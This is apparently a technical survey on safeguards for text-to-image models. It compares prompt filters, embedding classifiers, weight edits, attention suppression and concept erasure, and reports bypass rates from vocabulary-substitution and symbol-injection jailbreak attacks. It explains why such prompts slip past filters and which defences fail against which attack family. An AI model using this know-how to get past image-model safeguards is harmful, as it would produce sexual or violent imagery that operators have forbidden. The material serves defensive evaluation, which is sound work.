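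Checking only the prompt is a weak safeguard because words alone do not determine the picture. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors, each set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. NSFW Text Classifier caught between 11% and 46% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the dataset. Its results were identical for all five image models tested because it does not take the image model into account.

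### Prompt embedding: SafeGuider

A governor that reads the embedding works with the same representation that steers the image. GuardT2I translates the embedding back into text, while SafeGuider classifies it directly.

The text encoder turns the prompt into its 77 by 768 matrix, and SafeGuider takes the row for the end-of-sequence token. A small neural network with three layers reduces those 768 numbers to a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80% of their 19,860 labelled prompts, with the loss

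$$L = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{pos}}}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{neg}}}\sum_{\text{adversarial}}\log(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the score for prompt $i$, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ and $N_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of harmless and adversarial prompts. Averaging the two groups separately gives them equal weight despite their different sizes. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the image model unchanged.

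Any other prompt goes to a beam search, which looks for a safe version by deleting tokens. The search first removes each token in turn and records how much the safety score changes. It then tries combinations of deletions, keeping the six most promising after each round, for up to 25 rounds. A candidate must reach a safety score of 0.8, stricter than the 0.5 for an unedited prompt, and must also stay close to the original. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the two end-of-sequence embeddings,

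$$\frac{e_{\text{new}}\cdot e}{\lVert e_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The threshold is 0.5. A much higher one would work against the safety requirement, because the original embedding carries the forbidden meaning. The image model then draws from the embedding of the remaining tokens.

The search can only delete words. In the prompt about a man with a red umbrella, it could drop "red" or "umbrella" but could not replace the umbrella with a hat. A more serious limitation is that the same recogniser triggers the search and is used to check its result. The search tries many versions of a prompt and picks one that the recogniser scores highly, so it may pick an unsafe version that the recogniser wrongly scores as safe. This could explain why Jing and colleagues found more unsafe images from the full system than the recogniser's misses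 would account for.

### How well the embedding separates prompts

The case for using this one embedding rests on distances between groups of prompts, which Qi and colleagues measured with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Symbol-injection prompts scored 0.993 against harmless ones, about twice the 0.496 for vocabulary substitution. Symbol injection should therefore be easier to recognise, which makes sense because its strings of odd tokens look nothing like ordinary captions.

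These distances don't prove that the embedding separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, because the harmless prompts were all captions from one collection, while the adversarial prompts came from two other datasets. A classifier could score well by learning to tell captions from the way people write to image generators. SafeGuider's very low false positive rate on COCO doesn't rule this out, since COCO also consists of captions. Its results on I2P suggest that this may be happening, since it probably flagged nearly all the harmless non-sexual prompts there too. Running the recogniser on harmless prompts from real users of an image generator would be a good check.

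### Transfer to other models

Qi and colleagues also tested SafeGuider on two newer models.

| Model | I2P sexual prompts, undefended | With SafeGuider | Ring-A-Bell sexual prompts, undefended | With SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 60.26% | 5.37% | 92.04% | 0.01% |
| FLUX.1 | 64.55% | 6.44% | 96.43% | 0.41% |

CLIP scores on harmless captions changed by no more than 0.01. The table probably overstates the improvement, because the undefended figures must count unsafe images, while SafeGuider's appear to count prompts the recogniser missed, as they do in its main results.

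The method transferred to other models, but the trained recogniser was only partly reusable. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. One is the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the team could reuse the recogniser. For the other, T5, they compressed the embeddings from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and trained a new recogniser. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different CLIP encoder with 1,024 numbers per token, so it presumably needed a new recogniser too.

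### "Without direct access to model parameters"

The claim in SafeGuider's threat model is true in the sense that the method edits no weights and never reads the image network's weights. But the method relies on a text encoder, which has parameters too, and the governor also needs that encoder to produce training data for the recogniser.

If the operator runs a separate CLIP encoder instead, the governor will check an embedding that the image model may not use. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder also has only 77 positions, while FLUX.1 can take 512 text tokens, so a governor using that encoder for FLUX.1 would have to split long prompts or leave most of the text unchecked.

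The governor must also be able to change what the image model receives. SafeGuider only deletes tokens, so an operator could probably turn the remaining tokens back into text and send it to a closed service. This would not work for Embedding Sanitizer, which produces an altered embedding that may match no written prompt. It would be more accurate to say that SafeGuider doesn't need access to the image network's weights, but does need a text encoder, preferably the model's own, and the ability to replace the prompt.

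### Weights: SafeGen

SafeGen edits only the self-attention layers, which take no input from the text prompt. Li and colleagues chose these layers because nobody can list every phrase that suggests nudity, whereas explicit images resemble one another.

Training uses 100 sets of three pictures: an explicit photograph, a copy with a thick mosaic over the nudity, and an ordinary photograph of people. The text input is always blank. The team adds noise to the pictures and trains the network with two losses:

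$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_{t}\Big\lVert \epsilon_{U^*}(z^n_t,t)-\Big(\hat z^n_T-\hat z^m_T+\sum_{t}\epsilon^n_t\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\sum_{t}\big\lVert \epsilon_{U^*}(z^b_t,t)-\epsilon^b_t\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{U^*}$ is the edited network's noise prediction, $\epsilon_t$ is the noise added at step $t$, and $n$, $m$ and $b$ mark the explicit, mosaic and ordinary pictures. The first loss adds the difference between the explicit picture and its mosaic copy to the noise that the network must remove. Both pictures receive the same noise, so this difference reflects only the mosaic. Removing it along with the noise turns nudity into mosaic. The second loss is normal training, which keeps ordinary photographs intact.

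The edit affects prompted images because the same self-attention layers produce both predictions that guidance combines. Guidance gives the unconditional prediction a negative weight, so if the edit changed only that prediction, guidance would push the picture away from the mosaic.

To use SafeGen, the governor needs full access to the model's parameters and a set of example pictures for each category. The method therefore suits nudity better than illegal activities, which have no common appearance. It also suits U-Nets better than diffusion transformers, because FLUX, for example, has no attention layers that process only the image. Li and colleagues report that SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content, but in Qi and colleagues' tests it still produced unsafe images for between 15% and 70% of the sexual prompts in four other datasets. Its text-free design evidently does not make it immune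 to changes in wording.

### Denoising steps: attention heads

In a diffusion transformer, the governor can monitor how strongly the image draws on each word. Zhang and colleagues built their defence on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each block. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, or 1,368 in total.

For each token and head, the method averages the attention weights of the 5% of image tokens that attend most strongly to that token. Each token's 1,368 averages form a vector. In tests with 1,500 prompts about everyday objects, 5% of the heads accounted for 78.2% of the total, and different objects produced clearly different vectors.

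The governor builds one library of vectors for risky concepts and another for 100 safe objects. During generation it updates each token's vector at every step, giving the new measurement a weight of 20% and the running value 80%. It then calculates a risk score for each token in each head $k$:

$$\Phi_k=\max_i\Big[\cos(v,r_i)-\beta_{i,k}\max_j\cos(v,s_j)\Big]$$

where $v$ is the token's vector, and $r_i$ and $s_j$ are the risky and safe vectors. The factor $\beta_{i,k}$ is normally 1 and falls below 1 in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to safe ones, which makes the test stricter there. If the score is positive, the governor subtracts 50 times its value from the attention that image tokens pay to the word, before the softmax. In one example it suppressed "body" and "skin", neither of which a keyword filter could reasonably ban.

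On 100 explicit prompts, the method cut the sexual risk ratio on FLUX from 100% to 45.9%. The best competing method cut it to 61.3%, but most of the competitors were designed for U-Nets and the team had to adapt them. On Qwen-Image, the team's own method cut the ratio to 38.0%.

The 100% is the undefended model's total, so it doesn't mean that every prompt gave a pornographic image. Zhang and colleagues define the ratio by counting risky images, but the percentages for separate body parts add up to the total, which suggests that the ratio counts detected body parts. Bellies, armpits and feet make up 44% of the undefended total. Detections of female breasts, a better indicator of forbidden content, fell by just over half, from 40.5% of that total to 18.0%. The method therefore weakens the concept substantially but would not be enough on its own.

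A governor can act on a model's attention without any training, but it must be able to read and change that attention while the model runs. A third party using a closed service could not do this.

### Denoising steps: auditing the unfinished picture

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, took a different approach and repaired unsafe regions before the image was complete. At selected steps, GuardPaint decodes the latent into a picture and passes it to an auditor, a classifier trained on 82,000 images labelled safe, nudity or violence. If the auditor finds a problem, it also marks the region responsible. A second model redraws that region in five ways, and the auditor gives each version a value

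$$u=(S-S_0-0.01)^+\cdot\mathbf{1}[P\ge\tau_P]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F\ge\tau_F]\cdot B$$

$S$ and $S_0$ are the safety scores with and without the repair, $P$ measures visual quality, $F$ measures fidelity to the prompt, and $B$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppressed the unsafe content. The value is zero unless safety improves by more than 0.01 and both quality and fidelity pass their thresholds, $\tau_P$ and $\tau_F$. GuardPaint blends the best version into the latent and continues.

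Recognisable shapes appear only after about 70–80% of the denoising process, so the recommended setting is to audit only the last two steps. Each audit that leads to a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

The benefit varied by model. The attack success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94% with DACA prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.25% to 6.99% with SneakyPrompt on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from Jin and colleagues' benchmark instead of measuring them again, so small differences could come from the set-up.

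If no repair passes, GuardPaint keeps the original image, even though the auditor has flagged it. This protects harmless pictures from bad edits but could deliver an unsafe one. An operator who puts safety first should withhold the flagged image instead. The auditor also found only 78% of the nudity in its own test set, and GuardPaint cannot repair what the auditor misses.

Li, Wu and colleagues showed that a governor can decide much sooner if it uses the model's internal signals instead of a picture. Their method, CSTI, uses the two predictions that guidance already requires, one with the prompt and one without. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it subtracts the network's internal activations for the second from those for the first, and summarises the difference for a linear classifier. A flagged run stops at step 15, which saves over 60% of the generation time.

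With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, CSTI caught an average of 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, depending on the image model, while GuardT2I caught about 40%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GuardT2I had much lower miss rates but refused far more harmless captions. The comparison did not include SafeGuider, so it doesn't show that reading the embedding is inherently weaker.

CSTI needs a separate classifier for each model and each forbidden concept, and a model that computes both predictions. A 5% false positive rate is also high for a public service. If 1% of a million prompts were unsafe and CSTI caught 95% of the unsafe ones, it would block 9,500 unsafe prompts and 49,500 harmless ones.

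### Finished image and the layers around it

An image filter can check the generated image itself, including effects that no earlier check could predict, and it works with any model. But the service has to generate the whole image first, and the filter can only withhold or replace what it recognises.

Large services combine several of these positions, as ChatGPT Images 2.5 does with its checks on requests, inputs and outputs. According to its system card, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of biological misuse afterwards, and sometimes suspends accounts. The design has changed gradually. The 2.5 card describes the safeguards as having the same foundations as version 2.0's, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) traces those foundations to version 1.5. Prompts that got past one version are therefore worth retesting on the next, including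 Images 2.6, which has a separate card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

A single monitor checks both the inputs and the output. The finished image gives it new evidence, so it may catch a violation that it missed in the inputs. But if it misapplies part of the policy, it may make the same mistake in both checks. The card doesn't report results for each layer, so readers can't tell how often this happens. The larger model showed users an unsafe image for 2.86% of the adversarial prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, compared with 0.52% for sexual content. These percentages are consistent with seven prompts in 245 and one in 193, so chance may explain part of the gap.

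### Why layers must fail on different prompts

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 of 100 adversarial prompts. If they miss the same ten, the second adds nothing. If they miss different ones, together they stop everything. In general, when the safeguards miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share that gets past both lies between

$$\max(0,\;m_1+m_2-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(m_1,m_2)$$

Multiplying the two rates, which gives 1% in this example, is correct only if the failures are independent. Safeguards that use the same encoder or similar training data are unlikely to fail independently.

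Qi and colleagues' results include both a poor combination of safeguards and a good one. On the sexual prompts from META, a vocabulary-substitution set, OpenAI's text filter missed 96.87% and Amazon's missed 86.00%, so even with the least possible overlap, about 83% would pass both. Microsoft's text filter missed 83.02% of the same prompts but only 2.06% of the sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a symbol-injection set. ESD, which suppresses the concept inside the model, produced unsafe images for 21.38% of the META prompts and 84.77% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. A prompt would have to get past both Microsoft's filter and ESD, so the pair's attack success rate could not exceed 21.38% on META or 2.06% on Ring-A-Bell. Across all six sets of sexual prompts the limit is 35.32%, although each safeguard alone fails on more than 80% of at least one set. These limits apply only to the prompts tested,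 and an adversary who knew about both safeguards would look for prompts that defeat the pair.

When a filter fails, the outcome also depends on what lies behind it. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared two commercial image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to produce safer pictures. Seedream either blocks a request or lets it through, and it tends to produce highly toxic images when its filters fail. On the T2ISafety benchmark, the safe rate was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream. Both rates are low, and the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to this design choice alone.

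False alarms also accumulate across filters. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag up to 2%, so a second filter with nearly the same blind spots as the first may add too little safety to justify the extra refusals. The tester can check for this by running every prompt through every layer with blocking switched off and recording each verdict separately. A normal test stops at the first refusal, so it doesn't show whether later layers would have caught the same prompt.

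## Testing with vocabulary substitution and symbol injection

Text filters learn from examples of safe and unsafe text, while image generators learn from captioned pictures. Because their training differs, a filter can classify a prompt as safe even when the generator would produce a forbidden image from it. Vocabulary substitution and symbol injection exploit this gap in different ways, so a safeguard that resists one may fail badly against the other.

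### Why indirect wording works

Vocabulary substitution depends on meaning that the filter does not infer. The meaning may lie in a euphemism or in a combination of innocent words. In other cases the words refer to something harmless that merely looks like the forbidden thing. Tomato juice and blood have little in common in a text, but they can look the same in a picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, call prompts that exploit such resemblances visual synonyms. Their definition uses two cosine similarities between text-encoder embeddings. One, $s_{\text{harmless}}$, compares the visual synonym with a harmless control prompt, and the other, $s_{\text{explicit}}$, compares it with an explicit request. A visual synonym must satisfy

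$$s_{\text{harmless}}-s_{\text{explicit}}\ge\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a positive margin, so the encoder places it closer to the harmless prompt than to the explicit one. The finished image must nevertheless move away from the control's image and towards the explicit one.

Huang and colleagues compared the image model's internal activity for each prompt with its activity for a reference prompt that named the forbidden concept, to see when the forbidden meaning appears. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the activity for visual synonyms resembled that for harmless prompts in the early denoising steps and that for explicit requests only later. A safeguard that checks the prompt or its embedding runs before this happens. One that works inside the image model has a better chance of detecting the forbidden meaning, because about 10% of the attention heads accounted for nearly 70% of the effect for violence,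 and explicit requests activated the same heads.

This approach also has a drawback for the adversary, because the image model may simply draw the harmless thing that the words describe.

### Why odd tokens work

Symbol injection works because the text encoder produces vectors for any string of tokens, including one that no person would write. If those vectors are near the vectors for a forbidden concept, the image model receives something close to the explicit request, even though the string looks like noise to a reader.

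Such strings don't look like captions, so a filter can learn to detect them without predicting what images they would produce. Jin and colleagues tested this with prompts from the injection attack MMA-Diffusion, both in their original form and with all non-dictionary words removed.

| Text filter | Original prompts caught | Caught with non-dictionary words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 13.2% | 13.6% |
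| NSFW Text Classifier | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Google Text Moderation | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 87.5% |

Removing the odd words raised GPT-4o-mini's miss rate from 1.5% to 12.1%, so the language models apparently rely partly on the oddness of those words. They still caught most of the cleaned prompts, which means much of the unsafe meaning was in the ordinary words. The keyword matcher did badly on both versions because few of the prompts contained a word on its list.

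### SafeGuider's results by family

Qi and colleagues tested eleven safeguards on six sets of sexual prompts. The first three sets in the table use vocabulary substitution and the last three use symbol injection. Lower figures are better.

| Safeguard | META | I2P | SneakyPrompt | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 96.87% | 91.00% | 33.00% | 30.34% | 25.93% | 70.18% |
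| Azure moderation | 83.02% | 82.00% | 19.00% | 15.45% | 2.06% | 35.32% |
| AWS Comprehend | 86.00% | 85.00% | 24.00% | 13.00% | 25.00% | 63.00% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 37.88% | 25.00% | 6.67% | 3.37% | 1.65% | 14.68% |
| GuardT2I | 26.33% | 25.46% | 6.50% | 17.70% | 0.82% | 11.01% |
| Safety Checker | 64.50% | 40.28% | 35.50% | 53.09% | 7.37% | 28.75% |
| ESD | 21.38% | 32.44% | 38.50% | 51.12% | 84.77% | 77.92% |
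| SLD-Medium | 32.76% | 54.99% | 81.50% | 90.73% | 100.00% | 97.08% |
| SLD-Max | 16.04% | 49.19% | 52.78% | 84.83% | 81.21% | 91.25% |
| SafeGen | 13.99% | 54.14% | 15.00% | 19.10% | 41.02% | 70.00% |
| SafeGuider | 2.05% | 5.48% | 2.78% | 1.12% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion, shown at two strengths. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the table gives bypass rates for filters but unsafe-image rates for concept suppression. SafeGuider's row covers only its recogniser, which was trained on other prompts from META and MMA.

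Text filters are weaker against indirect wording than against injected symbols. OpenAI's tool missed 97% of META and 91% of I2P, but only 26% to 30% of MMA and Ring-A-Bell. GuardT2I missed about 26% of META and 25% of I2P, compared with 1% to 18% of the injection sets. Concept suppression tends to be weaker against injected symbols. SLD-Medium failed on 100% of Ring-A-Bell and 97% of P4D but only 33% of META, and ESD failed on 78% to 85% of those two injection sets but 21% of META.

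Two of the sets, P4D and SneakyPrompt, do not fit the pattern. P4D uses injection and SneakyPrompt uses substitution, yet all five text filters missed more of P4D than of SneakyPrompt. SneakyPrompt also defeated SLD-Medium 81.5% of the time, which is closer to the injection results than to META's.

One possible reason is that SneakyPrompt comes in two versions, one using natural words and the other invented tokens. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, tested both and found little difference for concept suppression. SLD-Medium removed 31% of the detected nudity with natural words and 27% with invented tokens, ESD removed 84% and 85%, and SafeGen removed 98% with both. The version used therefore probably does not explain SLD-Medium's failure, but it could matter for text filters, which they did not test.

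A better explanation may be how close the disguised prompt stays to an explicit request. SneakyPrompt replaces some words while trying to preserve the meaning, so the image model still receives a strong version of the forbidden concept. The surrounding words may also be enough for the text filter to recognise it. When Jin and colleagues had people label 200 prompts from the SneakyPrompt collection, probably the original requests, all 200 were sexual. In the same labelling, only 2.6% of I2P prompts were sexual, so many of I2P's supposed bypasses may not be attacks.

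### How much of the pattern comes from the test sets

A suppression method's failure rate depends on how often each prompt produces the targeted content with no defence. Huang and colleagues measured this baseline for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested several defences on the same prompts. The table gives the share of images their judge flagged as unsafe.

| Defence | I2P | Visual synonyms | MMA | Ring-A-Bell |
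|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 98% | 73% | 94% |
| ESD | 39% | 80% | 58% | 96% |
| SLD-Medium | 31% | 71% | 73% | 93% |
| SafeGen | 16% | 24% | 4% | 23% |
| SafeGuider, full system | 7% | 37% | 9% | 22% |

I2P produces far fewer unsafe images than Ring-A-Bell even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would seem to resist indirect wording better. Dividing each defence's rate by the undefended rate corrects for this. SLD-Medium left about 70% of the unsafe images from I2P and visual synonyms but nearly all of those from the two injection sets, so it does seem weaker against injection. ESD left 79% to 102% in every column, with no clear difference between the families. SafeGen left 36% on I2P but only 5% on MMA, the opposite of the expected family pattern.

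Even SLD-Medium's weakness seems to depend on the type of content. For violence, it cut the unsafe share from 49% to 23% on Ring-A-Bell and from 65% to 32% on visual synonyms, leaving just under half of the unsafe images in both cases.

These comparisons are approximate. The nudity test used 89 visual synonyms and 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, which gives margins of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The judge also counted bare bellies, feet and armpits as nudity. Of the 79 body parts the judge detected on MMA with a suppression method called AdvUnlearn, 77 were armpits. A stricter definition of nudity would lower many of the rates, possibly by different amounts for different defences.

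The SafeGuider row suggests, as Jing and colleagues' results did, that a flagged prompt can still produce an unsafe image after editing. The recogniser apparently missed none of the Ring-A-Bell prompts in Qi and colleagues' test, but the full system returned an image flagged as unsafe for 22% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts that Huang and colleagues generated. The 37% for visual synonyms (95% confidence interval 28% to 47%) also suggests that training on META did not prepare SafeGuider for every kind of indirect wording.

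### Results outside sexual content

For other unsafe themes, Qi and colleagues used two vocabulary substitution sets and one symbol injection set, which consisted of Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. They left ESD and SafeGen out of these tests because both target sexual content.

| Safeguard | META, other themes | I2P, other themes | Ring-A-Bell, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 99.16% | 97.41% | 82.77% |
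| Azure moderation | 78.56% | 85.23% | 2.73% |
| AWS Comprehend | 82.00% | 89.00% | 30.00% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 37.00% | 47.71% | 0.01% |
| GuardT2I | 31.24% | 33.68% | 2.27% |
| Safety Checker | 49.27% | 20.87% | 93.64% |
| SLD-Medium | 14.33% | 8.54% | 66.36% |
| SLD-Max | 3.36% | 3.02% | 16.11% |
| SafeGuider | 1.34% | 1.40% | 0.01% |

The text filters again did better against symbol injection than against vocabulary substitution, but for some safeguards the content category mattered as much as the attack family. OpenAI's tool missed 26% of Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts and 83% of its violent ones. Safety Checker, which inspects the image and so should not be affected by the prompt's wording, missed 7% of the sexual prompts and 94% of the violent ones. A test that covered both attack families but only sexual content would not reveal either safeguard's failure on violent content.

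### What happens when the filters work together

Qi and colleagues tested each safeguard separately. Jin and colleagues placed GPT-4o-mini before the image model and an image filter after it, then counted how many of 400 prompts per attack got past both and produced a harmful image. The table omits DACA and gives the lowest and highest results across seven image models. PGJ (perception-guided jailbreak) is the attack Huang and colleagues used to make their visual synonyms.

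| Attack | Family | Passed both filters | Judged harmful | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | Substitution | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.00% | 1.25–5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | Substitution | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA | Injection | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Injection | 0.50–0.75% | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |

PGJ's bypass rate is about ten times MMA's, but their attack success rates are similar. On FLUX.1-dev, MMA's success rate was slightly higher, at 4.25% against 3.25%. About half the PGJ prompts got through, but only one in 13 of those produced a harmful image. Every SneakyPrompt, MMA and Ring-A-Bell prompt that got through produced one, 367 out of 367 across the seven models. This is less surprising if each prompt was used to generate several images. The published alignment percentages for MMA and PGJ are consistent with ten images per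 prompt, and one harmful image in ten may have been enough to count as a success.

Ring-A-Bell's near-total failure here is consistent with its 100% success against SLD-Medium, because GPT-4o-mini checks whether a prompt looks strange and SLD-Medium doesn't. Jin and colleagues credit the text filter with blocking these prompts, but their figures combine both filters, so the image filter may have stopped some.

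The difference for indirect wording is harder to explain. Qi and colleagues' figures imply that if OpenAI's moderation tool stood in front of SLD-Medium, at least 46% of the I2P sexual prompts would pass the filter and produce an unsafe image, which is the smallest possible overlap between the two rates, 91.00% and 54.99%. For META the minimum is 30%. Both are far above PGJ's maximum of 6% in Jin and colleagues' test, so the studies' different measures, bypasses in one and harmful images in the other, don't fully explain the gap.

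The layers explain part of the difference. GPT-4o-mini is a much more sensitive text filter than OpenAI's moderation tool, and the image filter removes many of the clearest unsafe pictures before they reach the judge. The requests also differ. Jin and colleagues drew theirs from categories that include harassment and disinformation, where there may be no harmless object that looks like the forbidden content. Nudity and blood are easier to imitate. Huang and colleagues' visual synonyms covered only nudity and violence. Without a defence, 98% of the nudity synonyms and 65% of the violence synonyms produced images flagged as unsafe.

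An attack's success rate depends on the requests it is applied to, even when the attack and the filter stay the same. GPT-4o-mini missed 1.5% of the MMA prompts in the published collection. When Jin and colleagues applied MMA to their own 400 requests, at least 4.25% got past both GPT-4o-mini and the image filter.

### Are two families enough for a specification?

Testing each safeguard with both vocabulary substitution and symbol injection is a useful minimum. A developer who tests a text filter only on injected symbols, or SLD only on indirect wording, will probably overestimate the safeguard's strength. But SneakyPrompt and P4D show that the type of attack poorly predicts which safeguard will fail.

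Researchers also sort the attacks differently. Dhoot and colleagues treat SneakyPrompt, MMA, PGJ, DACA and Ring-A-Bell as five separate families. In their review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues describe I2P as a source of linguistic substitutions, but they then use it as their set of explicit prompts. Qi and colleagues say that substitution keeps the language natural, but I2P does poorly on perplexity, a common measure of naturalness that is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. I2P's perplexity is 2,587, compared with 86 for the prompts that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote for clarity in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Two developers could therefore both claim to have covered "vocabulary substitution" after testing very different prompts.

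A specification can avoid this problem by keeping the two families as labels and also recording properties that anyone can measure.

| Property of the prompt | How to measure it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strangeness | Perplexity, or the share of non-dictionary words | Whether a text filter relies on odd text |
| Hidden meaning | Share of readers who expect a forbidden image from the text alone | Whether a text filter can infer meaning |
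| Closeness to the explicit request | Cosine similarity in the image model's own text encoder | Embedding filters, and suppression tied to the text |
| Strength | Share of images that people judge unsafe with no defence | The baseline for every safeguard |

MMA's cleaned prompts show the advantage of describing prompts by their strangeness, closeness and strength instead of by attack family. The prompts came from an injection attack but contain only dictionary words, so their family is debatable, while the other three properties are not.

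### Building a test set that covers both

The tester should start by choosing forbidden requests from across the content policy's categories. Each request needs a plain version, at least one indirect version and at least one version with injected tokens. Published collections can supply some of these. For the rest, a small authorised team can run published attack tools on a closed system and keep the resulting strings out of its reports.

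Using the same requests for both families removes the biggest weakness of the comparisons above, where a difference between META and Ring-A-Bell could come from the wording or from the subject. It also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the indirect versions succeed for 60 of 600 requests and the injected versions for 42, with 30 requests succeeding in both forms. Because the requests are paired, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-percentage-point difference runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. With two unrelated sets of 600 requests, the same success rates would give an interval from −0.2 to 6.2 points, which includes zero.

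The next step is to remove prompts that don't work, and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is a useful example of how to do this. The team collected 12,251 prompts, used GPT-4o to rewrite them for clarity, dropped any that were too similar to another, and labelled the rest with GPT-4o and human checks. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and people removed the prompts whose images lacked the intended content, which left 6,432. In a later comparison, 74% of the images made from these prompts were risky, compared with 32% for I2P. People also recorded which visual elements made each image risky, which gives a judge something specific to look for.

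Adversarial prompts must skip the rewriting step, because clarifying them would remove both the indirect wording and the odd tokens. The validity check should also use the undefended version of the model that the operator plans to deploy. Otherwise the set will favour prompts that work on a different model and may leave out the ones most dangerous to the operator's own. Prompts that fail the check can stay in a separate group, since a text filter might still reasonably block them, but they should not count towards an attack success rate.

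Graded labels are also worth the extra work. *InGuard* (2026) describes a test set of 10,000 prompts scored from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore, and runs it on five open models, including Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2 [klein]. Grades let an operator set a threshold that matches its own policy and check whether a filter fails mainly on borderline requests or also on severe ones.

Each family needs its own harmless controls. For indirect wording, the controls are harmless scenes that resemble forbidden ones, such as a cook chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin in skin-coloured clothing. For injected tokens, they are harmless prompts with misspellings, product codes, rare names or words from other languages. A filter that blocks these prompts is treating unusual text as harmful, which would be unfair to many ordinary users. Huang and colleagues tested only five lookalike prompts for each concept,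 which was enough to provide examples but too few to estimate a false positive rate. Even zero false alarms in five prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

If the safeguard needs training data, all disguised versions of a request should go in the same set, because they are so closely related that training on one and testing on another makes the test too easy. At least one attack from each family should also be kept out of training.

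### Signs of a poor test set

The clearest warning sign is a missing baseline. If nobody has run the prompts on the undefended model, a low attack success rate may only mean that the prompts were weak. Qi and colleagues report a baseline for one of their six sets of sexual prompts, P4D, which has an 87.22% success rate on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. Compared with that baseline, ESD's 77.92% on the same set looks like only a small improvement, and SLD-Medium's 97.08% looks like no protection.

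A test set is also suspect if a superficial feature separates its harmful prompts from its harmless ones. A tester can check by training a simple classifier on only prompt length and the share of non-dictionary words. If the classifier performs nearly as well as the safeguard, the set mostly measures writing style. A set that uses photo captions as its harmless prompts and optimised token strings as its harmful ones would almost certainly fail this check.

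Averages across a family can also be misleading. SLD-Medium averages 56% over the three substitution sets, but its individual rates range from 33% to 82%. Reports should give results separately for each attack and category, with the number of prompts, so that readers can see when a rate is based on two or three successes, as Ring-A-Bell's is in Jin and colleagues' test.

Published prompt sets let evaluators test different safeguards on the same prompts, but they become less useful with age. Developers can train on them, and many date from earlier models built around a single CLIP encoder. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which presents a newer defence, acknowledges that tests on released prompt sets do not fully capture all deployment settings. An operator can use a published set to compare its safeguard with others and base its own requirement on new prompts, made from its own policy and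 checked on its own model.

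## Testing whether a suppressed concept is gone

If concept suppression works, a prompt that names the forbidden concept produces a picture of something else, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) points out that a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. A harmless picture could therefore come from a model that no longer has the concept, or from one that has it but no longer responds to its name. In the second case, an adversary may find another way to make the model draw it.

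### How the main methods work

SLD steers each picture away from a written description of unsafe content, as Han and Li explain in *ForceForget* (2026). It doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without SLD gets the original behaviour back.

ESD fine-tunes the model. For the forbidden prompt $c_e$, it trains the new model to predict

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)-s\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)\big)$$

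where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $s$ sets the strength. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of the difference in brackets, whereas ESD subtracts it. Guidance then magnifies the effect. With $s=1$, a guidance scale of 7.5 and an unchanged unconditional prediction, the new model moves 7.5 times the difference away from the concept.

ESD trains only on the chosen prompt, so a related prompt may still produce the concept. Fengpeng Li and colleagues (2026) found that using ESD on "nudity" shifted the model's predictions for "naked" but had little effect on "sexual" or "erotic". Their paper, *AEGIS*, is separate from the paper of the same name by Huang and colleagues on visual synonyms.

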